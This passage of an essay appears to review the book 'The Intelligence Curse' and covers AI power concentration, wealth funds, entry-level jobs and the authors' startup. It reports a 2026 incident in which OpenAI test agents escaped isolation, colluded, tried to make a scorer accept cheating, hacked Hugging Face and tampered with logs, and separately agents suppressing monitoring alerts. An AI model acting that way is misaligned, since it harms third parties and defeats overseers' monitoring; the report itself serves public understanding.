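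A real incident in July 2026 was hard to classify too. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped an environment meant to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents meant to work separately had been in contact, and that agents had spent days trying to get the test's scoring system to accept cheating. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

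The agents accessed five customer datasets, and Hugging Face found no effect on its other customer-facing models and datasets. Judged by the damage, this belongs with the malfunctions, but hundreds of agents working together toward a goal for days is hard to call a glitch. The book has no category for an AI that does limited harm on purpose, although it warns that companies and governments may be tempted to label such events as glitches. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reported that OpenAI announced an "unprecedented cyber incident".

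California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on November 16. Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight. Smalley (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that Bonta alleges OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reported that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

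Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court might instead count the people misled, which would make the total far higher. The orders Bonta is asking for matter more, because they could force the company to change how it tests its models.

METR made a milder proposal. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers doing or reviewing the work.

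The prediction that a small incident wouldn't bring centralization has held up so far. The lawsuit also points to an option the book gives little attention, holding AI companies responsible for harm under existing law. That requires a court and a prosecutor, but no new authority with control over AI.

### Spreading AI or holding it back

Drago and Laine reject three proposals for preventing disaster, largely because an authority strong enough to carry them out could also dominate everyone else. The campaign group PauseAI wants a global body that could decide when anyone may train a model with over 1 billion parameters, even if individual countries object. That threshold is below the size of GPT-2, a model from 2019. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, favored locking down the labs and launching a single national project. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated what reliable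 prevention might take by describing a society in which everyone wears cameras and microphones so that nobody can secretly prepare a mass killing.

This objection is strongest against a national project, which would own the AI and eventually much of the economy. A body that enforced a pause could forbid training but would have no superior AI of its own. It could still abuse that power, for instance by exempting a favored government, and PauseAI concedes that centralizing AI "might make takeover risks worse".

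Advocates of a pause or of central control can answer that diffusion is irreversible too. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and spreading AI spreads its dangerous abilities. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, has strong hacking abilities like those of the Glasswing model and safeguards that are easy to bypass. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Glasswing had given defenders a head start of about five months.

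In early October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert observed that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to the model (Blanco 2026, *GLM-5.3*). This is mildly reassuring, although victims often can't tell which tools an attacker used. Defenders can use GLM-5.3 too, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge.

Drago and Laine also argue that it would be harder for a rogue AI to take over a world in which many others had capable AI. They are replying to people who favor central control on the grounds that one careful developer is less likely to create a rogue system than many developers in a race. They grant that their argument fails if the rogue system can improve itself extremely fast.

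The faster AI improves, the more a given lead matters. By a rough calculation, if AI's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, a system five months ahead of all others can handle tasks about 2.6 times as long. If the horizon doubled every month, the same lead would mean tasks 32 times as long, and other people's AI would be much less help.

The reply also assumes the other AI systems would resist. In July, more than half of the agents in contact with one another joined the attack. They all belonged to OpenAI and were taking a hacking test, so a world with many different models might be safer. But if most people's agents were copies of the same few models, spreading AI would not create many independent defenders.

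The reply also doesn't help much with human misuse. Other people's AI can't undo the release of a pathogen, so the case for diffusion depends on having defenses in place first. Drago and Laine list "avert" first, but they don't explain what to do if AI spreads before the defenses are ready. A temporary limit on the most dangerous abilities, like the one Anthropic imposed with Glasswing, would give some time to prepare them, but it would also let a private company choose who gets those abilities.

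### Tying government to citizens

Some of the technology under "democratize" would give politicians a better idea of what people want. An AI trained on one person's values could act as that person's "digital advocate", and policymakers could consult thousands of these about a bill. Talk to the City, an early project of the AI Objectives Institute, gathers opinions in more detail than polls can. Such tools would help a government that wanted to serve its citizens, but one that didn't could use the same models of everyone's opinions to identify its opponents.

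Other tools would let citizens check on the powerful. AI could trace which companies had lobbied for a bill and what changes they probably wanted. An AI auditor could examine confidential records and reveal only whether an organization had followed the rules, which might help verify anything from a government's promises to compliance with an arms-control treaty.

An AI auditor would have to be trustworthy itself, and for now it would need its own auditor. Drago and Laine say language models have something like an impartial view, but they also complain that companies align models to corporate policy. Greenblatt noted that the agents in the July incident tried to tamper with logs. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts.

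Proof of personhood would let people show they are human without revealing who they are, which could keep bots out of online forums and stop fraudsters from claiming public benefits. The book's example is World Network, formerly Worldcoin, which scans people's irises. Regulators have been wary of it, and Spain's data protection agency ordered it to stop collecting this data in March 2024.

Drago and Laine also want AI to negotiate contracts that are now too expensive to arrange, and to enforce simple ones automatically. They would expand crowd-sourced fact-checking such as X's Community Notes, and give people AI tools that fetch what they want from social media without the addictive parts.

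The legal reforms are more familiar. They include campaign-finance reform, stronger anti-corruption laws, and a leaner, more competent bureaucracy. "History Is Yours to Write" also calls for faster courts and legislatures, because a president or prime minister with AI could otherwise act before anyone else had time to object. In the California case, for example, four months passed between the break-in and the lawsuit, which is longer than AI's time horizon now takes to double, and a verdict could take years. But a faster legislature can also pass bad laws before their opponents have organized.

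### Paying citizens from a public fund

Drago and Laine argue that governments should also prepare for a time when many people produce no immediate economic value. One option is a public wealth fund that owns shares in highly automated companies and must pay a set percentage to citizens. Another is a constitutional duty to meet people's basic needs. Either would keep consumer businesses going and give people money to start ventures of their own.

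The fund would have to be very large. Norway's holds more than $300,000 per inhabitant, so withdrawing 3% a year could pay each person about $9,000. The same amount per head in the United States would take about $100 trillion, more than three years of the country's output. A government could start with much less and let its shares grow along with the AI companies, but only if it bought them early.

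The US has taken some steps in this direction. In February 2025 President Trump ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund, and that August the government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. The government didn't promise citizens a payment in either case.

Alaska has paid residents an annual dividend from its oil wealth since 1982, under a formula in state law. In 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half, and the next year the state's supreme court ruled that the dividend needed yearly approval like any other spending. This happened in a working democracy whose voters liked the money, so a fund that people depended on to live would need much stronger protection.

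Such protection takes time, and Drago and Laine doubt there will be enough. They write that institutional solutions alone won't be stable, because the curse may set in before reformers finish. A law passed while leaders still need their citizens would remain in force once they no longer do, but people would then be relying on the government to obey it.

A constitutional guarantee would be harder to ignore than an ordinary law but much harder to pass. Americans last proposed and ratified an amendment in 1971, and people's advantage over AI in white-collar work could end before 2030. Ordinary laws are quicker to pass but easier to repeal. A fund that already paid every voter would have many defenders, as long as those voters could still remove a government that raided it. Drago and Laine count on diffusion to preserve that ability, so they don't expect democratic reform to last without diffusion.

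## What each group of readers is told to do, and what has been done

The closing chapter assigns the plan to five groups of readers. It gives four of them one sentence each and the young three, and it sets no deadlines or test of success.

### Governments and think tanks

Drago and Laine ask officials to forecast AI capabilities and think through solutions to the curse. Governments have done more forecasting than work on solutions. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests new models for dangerous abilities, published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, tracking how quickly AI is improving at tasks such as hacking and laboratory work. Officials need this information to prevent catastrophes, but they can't use it to predict what will happen to tax revenue.

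The US government has taken a small step toward addressing that question. Its AI Action Plan called for an AI Workforce Research Hub in the Department of Labor to study AI's effects on jobs and plan for larger and smaller effects. The plan relied heavily on retraining displaced workers, which helps only if employers still need people for other work.

A forecast of the curse would start with the government's budget. In fiscal 2024 the US government collected about $1.7 trillion in payroll taxes and about $530 billion in corporate income tax. If wages fell by 10% and payroll taxes fell in proportion, it would lose about $170 billion a year and need about a third more corporate tax to replace it, before counting any loss of personal income tax. The instruction could fairly be called done if a finance ministry published estimates like this every year and committed in advance to a response, such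 as paying into a public fund once payroll taxes drop below a set share of revenue.

Governments can also punish forecasters for bad news. In August 2025 President Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after a weak jobs report. Anyone who hopes to see early signs of the curse in official figures should want some protection for the statisticians who produce them.

Think tanks are told to design policies for a world after AGI. One good attempt is *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, in which the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood work out how a government could raise money as AI takes over the economy. While AI is displacing workers, they would rely more on consumption taxes. Later, when AI systems produce most of the value and use a growing share of resources, they would tax those systems directly.

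This is sensible public finance, but for Drago and Laine, the curse takes hold when a government depends on taxes from AI. A tax plan for life after AGI therefore needs political safeguards.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote for the research group Forethought, discusses the safeguards. It argues that a leader with loyal AI systems would no longer depend on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. It recommends, among other things, that developers check models for secret loyalties and prevent a few people from having sole access to the most capable ones.

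Research like this exists, but legislators need a bill they can introduce, so a think tank hasn't finished the job until it has a draft law, a cost estimate and a sponsor. Funding is also a worry, because a company that governments may want to tax is paying some of the people who study AI's economic effects. Anthropic's Economic Futures Program, which began in June 2025, gives grants for this research.

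### Staying at an AI company or leaving it

Drago and Laine give their hardest instruction to people at AI labs, asking them to examine their employer's incentives critically and help build internal governance that can overcome those incentives. Such governance works if it makes the company give up money or time it wanted to keep.

OpenAI seemed to have something like this in November 2023, when the nonprofit board that controlled the company fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he was reinstated, and he returned within five days. Many of them thought the board had acted badly and explained itself poorly. They also stood to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. So employees can overrule a board, but they may use that power against the kind of structure the book favors.

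Anthropic relied partly on written commitments, and in February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. The organizers of a November statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited this decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). A promise to pause alone is useful only when rivals are continuing, though there is a real argument for dropping it, because pausing may give the lead to a less careful rival. Anthropic could withdraw the promise because it controlled the policy, so employees who want a commitment to last should try to give somebody outside the company a veto over changing it.

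Some employees gave up on reform from within that autumn. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #81*, 2026). By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken" (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. On October 8 the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026).

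Leaving can do some good. Public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's resignation, and someone who leaves stops contributing to work they consider dangerous. But a person can resign only once, and afterwards they no longer see what the company is doing.

One argument for staying is that employees learn about new models and incidents long before the public does. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects whistleblowers at large AI developers, but chiefly those whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks. If those employees all quit, nobody left at the company has both the knowledge and the protection. Departures also change who makes the decisions. Suppose four of the ten people who decide on a release would vote to delay a risky model. If three of those four resign and nobody replaces them, only one of the remaining seven would vote for delay.

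A person can also be very worried about the future and still think today's work is acceptable. In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models to be low-risk. Someone who believes both has a reason to be at Anthropic when it tests its next model.

Staying makes the most sense for people who can delay something or who see evidence that outsiders can't. An engineer who makes models more capable but has no say over their release has a much weaker case for staying. Being paid in company shares makes it easy for people to keep finding reasons to stay, so it would help to write down in advance which events would make them leave.

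### Whether careers are closing to the young

Drago and Laine tell the young to get ambitious and start companies that keep people economically relevant, because "the traditional prestige paths are closing anyways". Drago also recommended taking career risks on the Future of Life Institute podcast. If those paths aren't closing, the advice could hurt people who follow it, since about half of new American businesses close within five years.

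The best-known test of the premise is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. It uses monthly records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, to compare jobs whose tasks AI can often do, such as programming and customer service, with less exposed jobs. By July 2025, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. Employment of software developers that age was almost 20% below its late-2022 peak. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

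Their design compares exposed and less exposed jobs within the same company in the same month, so the result can't come from a shock to the whole company, such as a downturn at companies that employ many young programmers. The decline also remained when they left out technology companies and computer occupations. It appeared mainly where people used AI to automate tasks, and not where they used it to augment their own work. The "diffuse" part of the book's plan depends on this distinction.

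Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger studied employers directly in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), using data on 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for people to integrate generative AI into its work. From early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms, by about 8% within six quarters, while senior employment kept growing. Almost all of the relative decline came from slower hiring rather than from people leaving. This is the pattern to expect in the first stage of pyramid replacement.

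Other explanations are possible. The Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT, and many companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. A change in US tax law that year also made software development more expensive for employers. Any of these could have hurt junior programmers more than their colleagues. Firms that advertise for AI specialists may also differ from other firms in ways that affect hiring.

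*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, links surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark to official records of their pay and hours. Chatbots had no significant effect on either through 2024, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 1%. These results can fit with the American ones if employers respond to AI by hiring fewer juniors, since existing workers would keep their pay and hours.

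Together, the studies make it likely that AI had begun to reduce entry-level hiring in some American occupations by mid-2025. It is still hard to tell how much of the decline was due to AI and how much to interest rates. AI has improved a lot since then, so its effect could be much larger now. But the studies don't show that prestige careers in particular were closing. Hosseini and Lichtinger found the largest declines among graduates of middling universities, and smaller ones among graduates of the most and least selective.

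Founding a company young is also less promising than its reputation suggests. Pierre Azoulay, Benjamin Jones and colleagues found in *Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (2020) that the founders of America's fastest-growing new companies were 45 on average when they started, and that experience in the same industry improved their chances. Entry-level jobs are where people get that experience. AI may make up for some missing experience by letting a small team do more. But the book argues that outsiders will lose their chance to beat incumbents once AI replaces talent. If so, a 22-year-old who waits until 45 to found a company will be too late.

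### The authors' own company

Drago and Laine address investors last, telling venture capitalists to "fund projects and products that will keep humans in charge". Almost any AI company can describe itself that way, so an investor needs a stricter test, such as whether the customer would get more or less out of the product after firing the person who uses it.

Drago and Laine took their own advice and founded Workshop Labs, a public benefit corporation (a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to profit). According to *Workshop Labs*, a profile on the jobs site Built In, the company had five employees and wanted to train "billions of models, one for each person". Its backers included the venture firms Character Capital and OVO Fund, and people from Anthropic and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. Drago and Laine also thank another backer, Brendan McCord, for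 conversations about the book's political theory.

Workshop Labs advertised a product called Garden. Users would add their personal data, after which new emails, documents and calendar events would keep the AI up to date. The company promised that the model would learn the user's voice and areas of knowledge, and called it "AI that makes you irreplaceable".

An employer could easily use a model that knows what an employee knows to replace that employee instead, so the outcome depends on who controls the model. Built In reports that Workshop Labs' answer was to make the data and the model "verifiably private", so that even Workshop Labs could not access them. This is a much stronger protection than a promise in a privacy policy, which new owners or managers could quietly change.

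In April 2026 Workshop Labs joined Thinking Machines Lab, whose founder, Mira Murati, had been OpenAI's chief technology officer. The lab had already raised close to $2 billion in June 2025 at a valuation of $10 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025). The chipmaker NVIDIA has also announced a "significant investment" in the lab and a plan to deploy at least a gigawatt of its computing systems for it. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

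Thinking Machines Lab's beliefs are close to the book's. Its July essay, *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, cites *The Intelligence Curse* for its central argument. The citation isn't independent support, since the book authors' company had joined the lab three months earlier. The essay also uses Hayek's argument about local knowledge. Its example is Toyota, which brought expert craftsmen back to an automated production line in 2014, on the theory that people must keep developing their own skill to teach the machines.

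Thinking Machines Lab explains more fully than the book why instructions to a shared model aren't enough. A prompt changes the model's surface behavior but not its deeper habits, and a central model that did change deeply on request would be easy to attack. Each lab also uses its current model to produce training data for the next one and to judge it, so successive models keep the same character, and every customer gets it. Thinking Machines Lab concludes that people's values have to go into the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

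Tinker, a service the lab launched in October 2025, lets customers do this. They supply the examples and the training method, and Tinker runs the computers. In one test described in Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026), a small open model used software tools correctly 42.9% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 63.2%, and a newer method from MIT raised it to 70.6%. The lab also reports that businesses have trained models that beat the leading general models at the businesses' own tasks, including financial judgment and hardware design.

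Thinking Machines Lab released the first model of its own, the open-weight Inkling, a week after the essay, as Constantin reported in *Thinking Machines Inkling* (2026). The lab's *Inkling* (2026) concedes that the model is not the strongest available, open or closed, and presents it as a good base for customization. The independent developer Simon Willison agreed that it wasn't a frontier model but welcomed it as a new American competitor to the open models from China.

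Inkling's size limits who can run it. It has 975 billion parameters. Only about 41 billion are active at a time, which reduces the computation needed, but a computer normally has to keep all of them in memory. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up about 490 gigabytes, which requires 16 high-end gaming graphics cards. A medium-sized company can afford that, but most people would have to rent the computing power. The lab has also previewed a smaller version, with 12 billion active parameters.

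### Whether joining a big lab spreads power

The best argument for the move is scale, since five people could not have trained a model like Inkling. Without good open models, a personal AI depends on whatever the big developers choose to sell. Thinking Machines also needs money to keep competing. In September it was in talks to raise another $5 billion to $6 billion (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*). By comparison, OpenAI reportedly raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

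NVIDIA would supply the lab's chips and about half of its new money. A chipmaker has some interest in decentralization, because it would rather sell to many AI companies than to three. But a lab that depends on one company for both computing and capital isn't very independent.

The customers matter more. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) describes Thinking Machines Lab's strategy as a bet that enterprises want AI they can customize, and the lab writes that their demands have shifted Tinker's focus toward speed, security and running finished models. A bank that trains a model on its analysts' judgment becomes less dependent on both OpenAI and those analysts. The lab would reply that knowledge keeps changing, so the bank will still need people to teach the model. The book makes the same bet about the first stage of diffusion, and both bets can hold only for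 a limited time.

Privacy has changed too. With Tinker, the lab promises that customers own their data and that it never trains on it. This is weaker than Workshop Labs' aim of making access impossible, because it depends on the lab keeping its promise.

Safety concerns may also limit how much Thinking Machines Lab gives away. The lab had four outside organizations test Inkling, and it trained versions to comply with harmful requests to see what someone could do after removing the safeguards. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that the lab released the model because other models at least as dangerous were already available. The lab plans to widen access to stronger models in stages, and may never release their weights. One stage is a hosted service like Tinker, where the provider can monitor customers and "revoke access". This is a reasonable way to handle a dangerous model, but people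 can't rely on an AI for their income if a company can cut off their access.

So far, the move has probably done more to free businesses from the largest AI developers than to free individuals from businesses. The move would look better if the lab released a personal model that the user owned, that nobody else could read, and that kept working after the user stopped being a customer. Investors also have reason to consider how these ventures end, since SpaceX bought the coding tool Cursor and the authors' own startup was independent for only about a year after the book appeared.

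### Readers the list leaves out

Most people aren't officials, policy researchers, AI employees, investors or aspiring founders. They can vote, but the chapter doesn't ask them to. This is an odd omission for a plan that needs campaign-finance reform and perhaps a public wealth fund. Eight in ten Americans already want the government to make protecting workers a priority, so a candidate who proposed a specific way to do it might attract support.

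Unions are missing too, although Drago and Laine list them among the things that could slow automation. Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that bars studios from treating AI as a writer or requiring writers to use it. They got enforceable limits within months, without waiting for a legislature. But a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers, so unions have the same reason to hurry as everyone else in the book.

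The advice to found companies can't reach many workers either. Roughly four million Americans turn 22 every year. Employing them all in firms the size of Workshop Labs would take 800,000 new firms a year, and that doesn't count older workers, such as a 50-year-old bookkeeper with a mortgage. Such workers could still benefit from tools others build or from shares in a public fund, but they would be waiting for others to act, which the chapter warns against.

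People in countries without AI companies have the fewest options. Their governments could lose taxes on wages while the profits went to foreign firms they can't easily tax. Canada tried a 3% tax on the revenue of large technology companies and dropped it in June 2025, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. A poorer country would have less bargaining power than Canada. People in poorer countries have the most to gain from good open-weight models, because a company in Nairobi or Dhaka can build on one even if its country has no AI lab, and no foreign supplier can take the model back.
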